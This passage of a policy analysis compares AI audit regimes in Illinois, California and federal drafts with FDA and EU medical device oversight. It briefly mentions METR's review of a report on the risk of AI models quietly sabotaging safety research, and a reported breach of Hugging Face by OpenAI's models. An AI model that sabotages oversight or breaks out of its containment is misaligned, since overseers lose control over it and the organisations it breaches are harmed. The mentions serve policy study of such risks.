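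The more important limit is that the developer writes the framework. Suppose Developers A and B from the EU example release their models in Illinois without stronger safeguards. Each model succeeded in 14 of 40 practice break-ins.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful break-ins | 14 | 14 |
| Its framework requires stronger safeguards from | 16 | 11 |
| Adds them before release | No | No |
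| Auditor's finding | Complied | Material deviation |

The two models are equally dangerous, but only B has broken the law, because the law penalizes developers that don't follow their own frameworks. B could avoid the problem next year by raising its threshold to A's. It would have to publish the new framework and a justification for it within 30 days, but nobody would have to approve the change.

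The audit therefore gives developers some reason to write loose frameworks. Publishing the frameworks counters this incentive, because researchers and journalists can compare A's threshold with B's and ask why A's is higher. That pressure may be quite strong for a company whose customers care about safety, but it is weak when thresholds are too vague for outsiders to compare.

Section 10 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and the developer made them in good faith. If A's website says that its model poses "minimal" cyber risk, an auditor checking compliance with Section 10 has to consider whether that claim is misleading given the test results. This is the closest an Illinois auditor comes to judging the risk itself, but the auditor is still checking whether A described the risk honestly. A could release a high-risk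 model and still pass if it described the risk accurately.

A compliance audit is still useful. If a company's framework promises that outside evaluators will test every model before release, customers can't tell whether the company skipped this step to meet a launch date, but an auditor can check the dates. The auditor can also find that the company's head of safety has no power to stop a release, which would be hard to learn from a Model Report.

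A clean audit report has no special legal effect. The law does not treat an audited developer as compliant, and the Attorney General can still bring a case against it. The report reduces doubt about whether the developer followed the required procedures, but not about whether its thresholds are right, and it gives the developer little to rely on later.

The penalties are also low for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with revenue of $500 million, the first penalty would be at most 0.2 per cent of revenue, compared with up to 3 per cent under the EU's AI Act. If an audit cost $2 million, a developer would save at least $1 million by skipping its first audit. But the missing report would be obvious, which probably matters more to these companies than the fine.

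### The federal safe harbour

Illinois lets a developer comply instead with a federal law, regulation or even guidance document that the state's emergency management agency has designated as equivalent. To be designated, it must meet three main conditions. Its standards for reporting serious incidents must be at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. Its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in a similar way. And it must require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting that are at least substantially equivalent to the Illinois audit.

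To use this route, a developer declares its intention to the agency. Illinois then treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it meets the federal requirements. If the developer violates those requirements, it also violates the Illinois law, so a single violation could lead to both federal and state penalties.

This gives developers more to rely on than the audit does, because the law itself protects them. It also avoids a second set of audits with slightly different rules. But the safe harbour becomes available only once a suitable federal regime exists, and developers would need it only if that regime left the Illinois law in place.

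### California's first plan: immunity for certified models

California's SB 813 originally offered developers a much larger reward. Under the March 2025 version, the state Attorney General would designate private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organisations. Each would write its own plan for certifying AI models and applications, which the Attorney General could accept or reject but not modify. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, certification would be a complete defence in court except against claims of intentional misconduct.

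The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that buys certified software for a fleet of self-driving vehicles. The company notices serious safety problems but deploys the vehicles anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not hold either the company or the software's developer liable, because neither intended the death.

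Certification would have removed almost all of a developer's doubt about whether a court might later find its testing careless. But it would have shifted the risk to people who had no say in the certification, and given the developer less reason to fix faults discovered afterwards. The committee compared the certificate to a ceiling on safety, since developers would do just enough to get and keep it.

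The certifiers would also have had an incentive to be lenient, because they would have competed for developers' business and leniency would have attracted more clients. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier and estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the necessary expertise.

Supporters thought private bodies could keep up with AI better than a government agency. A group of academics and civil society experts wrote that AI's future abilities were too hard to predict for traditional regulation. They argued that independent experts could develop strong standards and update them while remaining accountable to the state. This is a good reason to let experts write the standards, but it doesn't justify an injured person losing a claim when the experts get them wrong.

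The Consumer Attorneys of California made the strongest objection to the immunity. They noted that courts already consider whether a company followed industry standards or reasonable safety practices, so a developer that met a certifier's good standards could tell the court so without needing immunity. The immunity would also protect a developer whose certifier had bad standards. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute objected to giving private bodies public authority under such general instructions. It also pointed out that a developer would keep its protection even while the Attorney General was removing the certifier's designation.

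Trade associations also opposed the bill, although their members stood to gain the immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "acceptable mitigation of risk" had no objective criteria, and that the Attorney General's office was the wrong place for technical decisions. TechNet, which represents technology companies, wanted the state to use established standards bodies such as ISO. Their opposition suggests that developers value protection from lawsuits less if they can't tell what they must do to get it.

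### From immunity to a piece of evidence

On 29 April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption. A court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care until someone produced evidence to the contrary. The presumption covered only developers, so the company running the self-driving vehicles would have had no special protection.

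This was a larger retreat than it may appear, because the injured person in an ordinary negligence case already has to prove that the defendant was careless. A presumption that can be rebutted by contrary evidence mainly defeats claims with no such evidence, many of which would have failed anyway.

The bill stalled in committee in May 2025 and passed the Senate in January 2026 by 31 votes to 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). By June it had become a plan for a state commission that would publish two tiers of standards. A "minimum compliance standard" would test whether a system met California law, while an "advanced safety standard" would test whether it substantially exceeded the legal minimum and followed emerging best practice. Designated auditors called independent verification organisations would apply the advanced standard.

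The June version did not specify what effect an audit would have in court. An amendment agreed in July added that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, and the final law kept this wording.

An invented example shows how these changes affected a developer's decision whether to pay for certification. Suppose the developer of the self-driving software has a 10 per cent chance each year of being sued for $50 million, and without certification would lose 40 per cent of such cases. Its expected cost without certification is $2 million a year.

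| Version of SB 813 | Effect of certification or an audit in court | Chance of losing a case | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | 0% | $2 million |
| April 2025 | Presumption of due care until someone produces contrary evidence | 30% | $500,000 |
| June 2026 | None stated, but a court could consider the audit | 35% | $250,000 |
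| Signed law | Relevant but not conclusive | 35% | $250,000 |

If the audit costs $400,000 a year, the developer would pay for it under either 2025 version but not under the later ones. The exact percentages are guesses. The last two rows are equal because, if the Consumer Attorneys are right, courts could already consider a developer's compliance with a good standard, so the new clause mostly confirms this.

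The law would have produced the saving in the first row only by stopping the pedestrian's family from recovering their loss, so society as a whole would have saved nothing. The final version leaves the cost of accidents with the companies that can prevent them, but gives those companies little legal reason to hire an auditor.

### Why the commission disappeared

The two-tier plan would have addressed adequacy more fully than the version that became law. The commission would have had to write criteria for whether a system's level of risk was "appropriate" given its purpose, the people affected, and the likelihood and severity of harm. Such criteria might eventually have settled whether a four-point gap between women and men was acceptable in the CV-ranking tool.

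The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the plan partly because a standing commission could revise its standards more easily than the legislature could amend a statute. It also liked the higher tier, which would have given careful developers a credible way to show that they exceeded the minimum.

The Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could understand AI in health care, finance, transport and every other sector. It argued that established standards organisations bring together thousands of specialists over many years. It also asked whether the standards would be advice or, in effect, regulation, and whether the commission would have to follow the usual procedure for making regulations.

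This last criticism was fair. A voluntary standard can become almost compulsory once courts and customers expect developers to follow it, so the people affected should be able to comment on it beforehand. The point about expertise was weaker, because the bill already required working groups. The EU's experience also suggests that involving thousands of specialists over many years has drawbacks, since its standards organisations missed two deadlines.

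TechNet was concerned about duplication. Ohio was considering a bill on verification organisations and Connecticut was considering a pilot programme, so a developer could face several incompatible definitions of best practice. Common standards would be cheaper for national companies, but California's were to be voluntary, so a developer could choose not to use them.

In August the legislature dropped the commission and both tiers. The Assembly approved the new version 67 to 6, and nobody in the Senate voted against it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

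### What the signed law does

The law gives the work to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency. By 1 January 2028, the agency must develop application requirements for verification organisations, criteria for designating them and procedures for suspending them, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law sets no separate date for the first designation, so developers may have to wait past that deadline for an approved organisation.

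An applicant must show its qualifications and describe the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency considers whether the applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, has enough technical staff, and is independent of the companies it would examine. The agency can suspend or end a designation for reasons such as a misleading audit report, poor documentation, a conflict of interest or weak cybersecurity. Each designated organisation reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its standards, methods and funding.

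This partly answers trade associations' objection to a related bill, AB 1405. In their letter, they called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and asked for qualified, independent auditors who would face consequences for misconduct. The Assembly committee took this to mean that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of a system for choosing and supervising auditors. On this view, it makes sense to approve auditors before deciding whether anyone has to use them.

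California's framework is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The state publishes criteria for the auditors but doesn't endorse any AI system. Failure to comply with a standard doesn't by itself make a developer liable.

Unlike the Illinois law, California's covers AI systems of every size and purpose. The developer of the CV-ranking tool could pay a designated organisation to examine its scores and show the report to employers. The clause on lawsuits now covers "harm" generally, while the 2025 version covered only personal injury and property damage. So if a rejected applicant sued, the developer could introduce the audit as evidence that it had tested for bias. The applicant could reply that the auditor had never looked at people with career breaks, and the court would decide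 how much weight to give the audit.

The clause applies to an audit performed "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter", but the agency no longer has to write standards for AI systems. It must identify and consider existing standards when it develops its criteria for auditors, and its working groups will discuss more. Developers won't know which audits qualify until the agency makes clear which standards it has "identified". The clause also doesn't specify whether a designated organisation must perform the audit, so using a good standard may matter more in court than using a state-approved auditor.

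### Who pays the auditor

In both states, the company being examined normally pays the auditor. Illinois prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making any payment, or its amount, depend on the audit's results. California's criteria for verification organisations allow payment at reasonable market rates but also rule out payment that depends on results. The criteria also cover operational and managerial independence.

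These rules prevent a developer from paying a bonus for a favourable report, but not from hiring a different auditor the next year. Suppose an auditing firm's only clients are four frontier developers, each paying $3 million. If it reports a serious deviation at one of them and loses the contract, it loses a quarter of its revenue, even though nobody has broken the rule on payments. The problem is worse in frontier AI than in ordinary accounting because auditors have so few potential clients.

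The shortage of qualified auditors slightly reduces a developer's leverage over its auditor. If only a handful of firms can do the job, a developer can't easily replace a strict one. But a firm may also find it difficult to stay independent when the same few specialists move between developers and auditors, so the Illinois requirement to list the staff and their conflicts of interest is useful.

Anthropic, in a policy proposal that the Assembly committee quotes, suggested government funding or a pool of money so that evaluators would not depend on any single developer. Illinois could adapt its existing plan for funding the law, under which its emergency management agency will charge large developers a proportional share of the cost of running it. If the agency collected audit fees the same way and chose the auditors, a developer could no longer dismiss a strict one, but the state would need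 enough expertise to choose well.

### Licensed auditors in the federal draft

The Great American AI Act, a federal proposal, would have private auditors answer the question that Illinois leaves out. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It would require every large frontier developer to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body.

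The auditors would check compliance, as in Illinois. They would also assess whether the developer's framework achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. In the example above, an auditor would have to decide whether Developer A's threshold of 16 was low enough, as well as whether 14 was below it.

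This would reduce doubt about adequacy much more than the Illinois audit, provided that auditors reached similar conclusions. If one accepted 16 and another insisted on 11, developers would choose the first. The main safeguard against this is CAISI's power to revoke the licences of auditors that lost their independence, used obsolete methods or broke the rules. CAISI would also receive every audit, so it could compare auditors' decisions.

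The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argues that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator and can draw on the same technologies as the developers. These organisations could probably also pay specialists more. But their agility is of limited use if CAISI can't tell a good audit from a bad one. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay critical technical experts above the normal federal scale.

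The draft also protects the auditors from lawsuits over losses caused by models they have audited. A small auditing firm could not survive a claim for a billion-dollar catastrophe, so without some protection few firms might enter the market. But complete immunity would also remove a reason to be careful, much as the first version of SB 813 would have done for developers. A cap on liability, or protection only for auditors that followed CAISI's standards, would keep more of that incentive. (Courts have faced similar questions about the liability of medical device certifiers.)

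Developers would face audits twice a year and fines of up to $1 million a day for some violations. For three years, the federal law would override state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, but not general laws or state rules on how people use AI. The override could therefore suspend Illinois's audit requirement before the first report came out, and the requirement could return after the three years if Congress let the override expire.

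Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reports that the sponsors have since moved the frontier provisions into a separate bill. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, also includes independent audits, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

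In August, after OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and for new language in the bill on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

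### What outside review has shown so far

Outside audits of software predate the current AI laws. The Assembly committee recalls that American Airlines extended its flight-booking program to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit found that the program put American's flights at the top of the results, even when they were longer or more expensive. The company's president openly defended the practice, and regulation followed.

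That audit was useful because it examined how the program affected customers. An audit that checked whether the airline followed its own policy might have found nothing wrong, because the policy was to list American's flights first.

Frontier developers now support reviews that go beyond compliance, at least in principle. Under Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, an independent evaluator would publish a review of a developer's risk report. The evaluator would assess whether the report contained enough information, its analysis was rigorous, its redactions were appropriate, and its conclusions about the level of risk were right. The evaluator would have access to the unredacted report and the most capable models, and could question the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for regulation like that of aviation, with the power to block a release.

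METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already carried out a voluntary review of this general kind. It examined a pilot report that Anthropic published in October 2025 on the risk that its models would commit sabotage, for example by quietly undermining safety research. METR had access to information that was not in the public version, and assessed whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It agreed with the overall conclusion, though not with every argument for it.

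METR's review shows that an outsider can examine the reasoning in a risk assessment and publish disagreements with it. It is weak evidence about how compulsory audits would work, because Anthropic volunteered for the review and supplied much of the information. A company that expected a bad result could have declined. METR also assessed how large the risk was but did not settle whether a "very low" risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

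### How much assurance an audit gives

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. One might spend a week reading the developer's documents, while another might spend months interviewing staff, inspecting records and rerunning tests. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish between such audits.

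The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems, in which the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides. Higher levels require deeper access and more independent checking. At the highest level, verification is continuous and should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

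The levels describe how confident a reader can be in the auditor's findings, not how safe the model is. A top-level audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that Developer A had followed its framework even if A's threshold was too high.

Illinois doesn't specify a level of assurance. Its auditors must describe their methods and the information they reviewed, so an informed reader should be able to distinguish a week of reading from months of testing, unless the developer redacts too much of the description. A customer who sees only the summary may find the same words, "substantially complied", for both audits. Requiring auditors to state an assurance level in the summary would be a simple improvement, and it would let developers that paid more for a thorough audit show that they had one.

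## Medical devices: guidance, certification and their measured effects

The Illinois audits of AI developers don't start until 2028, so nobody can measure their effects yet. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated medical devices under broadly the same system since 1976, and economists have used its files to estimate how guidance and review affect companies and patients. Many newer devices are also AI systems. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices in September 2026.

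### Risk classes and routes to market

The United States and the EU both sort devices by risk, and the class largely determines who checks a device before sale.

| Risk | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Class I: general rules, usually with no review before sale | Class I: the manufacturer normally declares conformity itself |
| Medium | Class II: usually a "510(k)" submission to the FDA | Classes IIa and IIb: a notified body |
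| High | Class III: premarket approval by the FDA | Class III: a notified body, with the closest examination |

In a 510(k) submission, a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If no such device exists but the risk is low or moderate, the company can use the De Novo route, which creates a new device type that later companies can cite. IntuitionLabs found that 96.2 per cent of the listed AI devices came through 510(k), 2.5 per cent through De Novo and 1.3 per cent through premarket approval.

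The 510(k) comparison removes some doubt about adequacy, because the developer has a real product to match. But if the older device was poor, a new one can match it and still be poor.

In the EU, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, so its developer needs a notified body. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, consider this rule a problem for AI developers. (One of them works for Philips, which sells such software.)

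### How a reviewer checks the manufacturer's risk file

The manufacturer still assesses the risks itself. Many manufacturers follow ISO 14971, an international standard that sets out a structured risk management process, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

Suppose a company develops software that marks suspected tumours on chest scans. Its risk management file would list what could go wrong, such as a missed tumour on a scan from an unfamiliar make of scanner. For each hazard, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, adds a safeguard and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 14971 requires the company to set criteria for acceptable risk, but neither the standard nor Article 9 of the AI Act supplies them.

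A notified body examines the file with the rest of the technical documentation for every class III device, but for most class IIa and IIb devices it examines only a sample. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) will require the body to concentrate on what has changed when it renews a certificate, including updates to the risk analysis.

A clinical study of medical software can weigh harm and benefit for the same group of people, because patients bear the risk of a missed tumour but also benefit when the software finds one that the radiologist overlooked. Reviewers of the CV-ranking tool lack this advantage, because the tool mainly benefits employers, while the harm falls on rejected applicants.

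### The cost of going first

The best evidence on guidance comes from *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017), which studies how long the FDA took to approve high-risk devices. According to an early version of the paper (Stern, 2014), the data cover approvals from 1977 to 2007.

The FDA assigns a product code to each type of device, such as implantable defibrillators. Stern compared the first device of each type, the pioneer, with the device that followed it.

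Pioneers spent 34 per cent (7.2 months) longer in the approval process than followers. This implies that a follower typically waited about 21 months and a pioneer about 28. Earlier research on drugs, by contrast, had found that early movers were approved faster.

Stern estimates that a delay of this length costs more than 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. It also takes up 16 to 21 per cent of the time a pioneer can expect to sell without competition, according to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. Smaller companies seem to avoid being pioneers. The share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 per cent lower among pioneers than among followers.

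*Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* summarises two plausible reasons for the delay. Reviewers may have struggled to understand a new technology, or the company may not have known what its application required, such as which clinical trials to run and how to present the results.

Stern's results support the second explanation. Approval times were largely unrelated to the technology's novelty, but they fell meaningfully after the FDA published objective guidelines for the type of device in question. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* also presents missing guidelines as the main cause of slow approvals.

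For example, suppose a company runs a six-month trial of a new implant, and the FDA decides after reading the application that it needs twelve months of results. The company has to follow its patients for another six months and apply again. If the FDA had said so in a published guideline, the company would have planned a twelve-month trial from the start.

Without guidelines, the first company to seek approval for a new type of device pays to find out what the regulator wants, and its competitors can learn from the result for much less. Regulators therefore have good reason to publish what they learn from early cases.

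### What Stern's findings mean for AI

The study supports guidance on adequacy, because the companies already knew they needed approval but were unsure what evidence would be enough. It is much less informative about guidance on scope.

The FDA's guidelines were also objective, in that a company could learn from them what to test. The GDPR guidelines offer employers nothing comparable. The planned harmonised standard on AI risk management might come closer to the FDA's guidelines if it specifies tests and measures.

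The guidelines may not explain all of the improvement. The FDA chose when to publish each one, probably after its staff had gained experience with that type of device, so the staff might have become faster anyway. The study also covers only devices that the FDA approved, so it leaves out companies that gave up or never applied.

A more basic difference is that Stern measured time in review, and the developer of the CV-ranking tool has no reviewer to wait for. Guidance could still save the developer legal fees and repeated tests, but the 7.2-month figure can't be used to estimate those savings. A faster approval also doesn't show that the risk assessment was better. The EU could run a similar study on biometric AI systems, which may need assessment by a notified body, by recording how long assessments take before and after a harmonised standard appears.

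### Whether less review makes products more dangerous

Officials can also reduce uncertainty by requiring less. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers used FDA records, patents and health insurance claims to study what happened when the FDA loosened its rules for some types of device. Companies, especially smaller and less experienced ones, produced more and better new technologies. Prices of medical procedures fell.

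Severe adverse events did not increase, and they declined for mature technologies and where companies faced greater liability. Rogers suggests that technical standards and the threat of lawsuits partly replaced the earlier review.

This gives some support to the EU's decision to let developers of hiring software assess themselves, but both substitutes are weaker in hiring. Most of the harmonised standards for AI are missing. An applicant ranked 300th out of 400 is also unlikely to sue, because she may never learn that software ranked her, while a patient is much more likely to notice that an implant has failed.

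Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, come to a more favourable view of testing before sale. They used differences between US and EU device rules to estimate what doctors and patients learn from stricter tests, and set this against the cost of entering the market later. In their model, the US rules were about as strict as they should be, while the EU would have gained from more testing. (The EU has since tightened its rules.)

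The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Rogers examined device types for which the FDA had decided lighter rules were enough, so the result may not apply to new, high-risk products. A regulator that wants to relax its rules for AI should probably start with systems with a long record of use and harms that people can detect.

### Pre-Cert: certifying the developer

In July 2017 the FDA began Pre-Cert, a pilot in which it would examine a software developer's general practices so that it could review less of each product. The FDA reasoned that software companies update their products far more often than makers of traditional devices do, while the medical device law dated from 1976.

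Under the plan, the FDA would first carry out an "excellence appraisal" of the company, covering areas such as testing, risk management and staff. A company that did well would get a shorter review of each new product and would then send the FDA data on how the product performed in use.

The FDA chose nine companies, including Apple and Fitbit, from more than 100 applicants, according to Applied Clinical Trials. It stopped at nine because a federal agency needs clearance before it can collect the same information from ten or more, as the FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains.

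The FDA tested the idea on past applications by replacing some of the usual software documents with a summary of the company's appraisal. Reviewers could work with a detailed report, or with a brief statement that the company had passed if they weren't expected to look further. A general summary was the worst option because it raised more questions than it answered. The same problem could arise in Illinois, where many customers will rely on the summary of an audit.

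The appraisals were more successful. The FDA identified 250 indicators and measures that companies used and grouped them into nine categories, including complaints, defects and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version of the software). It learned more from indicators of how well a process worked over time than from the written procedures alone. An auditor of the CV-ranking tool's developer could therefore read the complaints procedure and also count how many complaints about bias led to a change in the software.

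The FDA wanted to keep the design open, so it didn't set its criteria before the first appraisals. The results were therefore not specific enough to support a decision about a product.

The most important finding for AI is the FDA's conclusion that appraising a company for certification could not replace a review of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. These reviews were particularly valuable for novel and higher-risk devices. The FDA could not yet say for which low-risk devices an appraisal alone would be enough.

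### Why the FDA needed new powers

Some people doubted from the beginning that the FDA could run such a programme under existing law. Citeline's *US FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program* reported that at least one medical technology group thought the programme needed approval from Congress.

The FDA came to a similar conclusion when it ended the pilot in September 2022. It could not make companies provide more information than the law already required. The nine companies volunteered a lot of information, but in such different forms that the FDA had trouble developing a consistent method.

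The pilot also had to use the De Novo route, which left few suitable products. If the FDA had created special conditions for a participant's new device, those conditions would have applied to every later, substantially equivalent device, including devices from companies the agency had never appraised.

Pre-Cert is better evidence about these legal obstacles than about safety, since the FDA did not report whether certified developers sold safer products. It does suggest a sensible division of work, in which an assessor could examine once how a company tests and updates its software, then concentrate on the product's own results. Someone would still have to run CVs through each important version of the CV-ranking tool.

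### Approving future changes in advance

The FDA generally evaluates a device at one point in time and requires a new submission for important changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. In 2019 the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan as a way for AI devices to avoid this requirement.

A company submits its predetermined change control plan to the FDA with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes to the device, how the company will develop and test them, and their likely effect on benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) contains the current guidance.

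Fibresolve is AI software that helps diagnose a lung disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The company also had to confirm that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

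The company with the tumour software might have a plan that lets it retrain the model on new scans, as long as the software still finds at least 92 per cent of tumours and does no worse for any listed group.

| Proposed update | Can the company release it under the plan? |
|---|---|
| Retraining raises the detection rate from 93 to 94 per cent, and no group does worse | Yes |
| Retraining raises the overall rate to 95 per cent, but the rate for women falls by 4 points | No, it fails the test for groups |
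| The software also starts to detect heart disease | No, this is a new use |
| The company replaces the model with an entirely different one | No, the plan covers only retraining |

These plans address the doubt about reliance more directly than most of the AI schemes do, because the company knows before it starts work which changes it can make, and the FDA has already accepted the tests. China's register, by contrast, gives little indication of when a changed chatbot needs a new filing.

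Few companies use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), however. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 (5.4 per cent) of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of the plans they examined, 72 per cent included all four elements they looked for. The study relied on FDA databases, so some plans may contain elements that the public record omits.

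Dabek and colleagues call the low use a missed opportunity and say the barriers are still unidentified. Timing may be part of the explanation, because the FDA issued its final guidance only in December 2024. Companies also have to predict their changes before the product goes on sale, which is difficult in such a fast-moving field. Freyer and colleagues add that a plan is only as flexible as the regulator allows.

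The AI Act contains a similar exception for changes that the developer defined in its original conformity assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of those changes must be. Another difference from the FDA's system is that the CV-ranking tool's developer, which uses internal control, would both write the plan and decide whether it was good enough.

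### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. About 300,000 women received them, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017). The German certification company TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body and had approved its quality system.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It didn't examine the company's business records or order tests of the implants. The French authorities discovered the industrial silicone in 2010, and PIP became insolvent.

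Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received her implants in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for compensation. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown TÜV Rheinland that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what a notified body had to do (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment in the case*, 2017).

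Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* reports the Court of Justice's ruling of 16 February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But a notified body with evidence of a possible fault had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.

The court also held that the notified body's work serves to protect patients. It left national courts to decide whether a patient could claim compensation from a careless notified body. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland*, complain that this returned the main question to the courts that had asked it.

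Those courts had already disagreed. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it, while the German courts had rejected every claim.

After the ruling, Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because TÜV Rheinland had no evidence that should have made it suspicious. In February 2020, the same court accepted in a health insurer's case that a careless notified body can in principle owe patients compensation, and returned the case to a lower court. In France, the Court of Cassation overturned a judgment in TÜV Rheinland's favour in October 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent in May 2021.

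### What PIP means for certifiers of AI

PIP's deception shows that an announced audit can reveal little about a dishonest company, because an auditor who reads the documents the company has prepared will usually find what the company wants. In response, the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices made unannounced audits compulsory. The equivalent for the CV-ranking tool would be to test the version customers are using, without asking the developer to supply a copy.

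Liability would give certifiers a reason to make such checks, but the damages can far exceed what a certifier earns from auditing one factory. If each of the 300,000 women had received €10,000, the total would have been €3 billion. A certifier that faces this risk will charge more, take longer or refuse unusual products.

TÜV Rheinland, the certifier, couldn't tell in 2008 how much checking was enough to comply, and years of litigation didn't settle the question, since courts in two countries reached different conclusions about the same factory. Legislation on AI auditors could avoid some of this uncertainty by listing the minimum checks and stating who can claim compensation if an auditor omits them.

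### The shortage of notified bodies

The 2017 regulation raised the requirements for devices and notified bodies at the same time, and it required new certificates for existing devices. Only 18 notified bodies had been designated by 2020. The number rose to 42 in 2023, according to the *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the notified bodies' association.

The EU extended the transition period for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, partly because notified bodies had limited capacity (European Commission, 2025). It feared that hospitals would run out of important devices.

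By 28 February 2026, 52 notified bodies had received 31,902 applications under the regulation and issued about 18,000 certificates, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). Subtracting certificates from applications doesn't give the exact backlog, because one application can lead to several certificates and some applications concern changes to certified devices.

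Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev (2026), in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, report a median of 19 to 22 months from application to certificate. Most of this time comes after the contract. Among notified bodies with certificates covering both the quality system and the product, 51 per cent needed 13 to 18 months from contract to certificate, and another 41 per cent needed longer.

A shortage of staff is only part of the problem. The Austrian National Public Health Institute also asked why notified bodies had refused applications.

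| Reason for refusal | Times given | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the notified body's designation | 156 | 30% |
| Incomplete application | 131 | 25% |
| Wrong classification of the product | 85 | 16% |
| Too few resources at the notified body | 30 | 6% |
| Wrong assessment procedure | 13 | 2% |
| Other | 109 | 21% |

Of the 52 notified bodies, 38 said that at most half of the submissions they received were complete. This is consistent with Stern's finding, since clearer instructions should lead to fewer incomplete files. But the notified bodies were describing their own work and have an interest in blaming applicants. A notified body that lacks staff can also accept an application and process it slowly, and the delay wouldn't be counted as a refusal.

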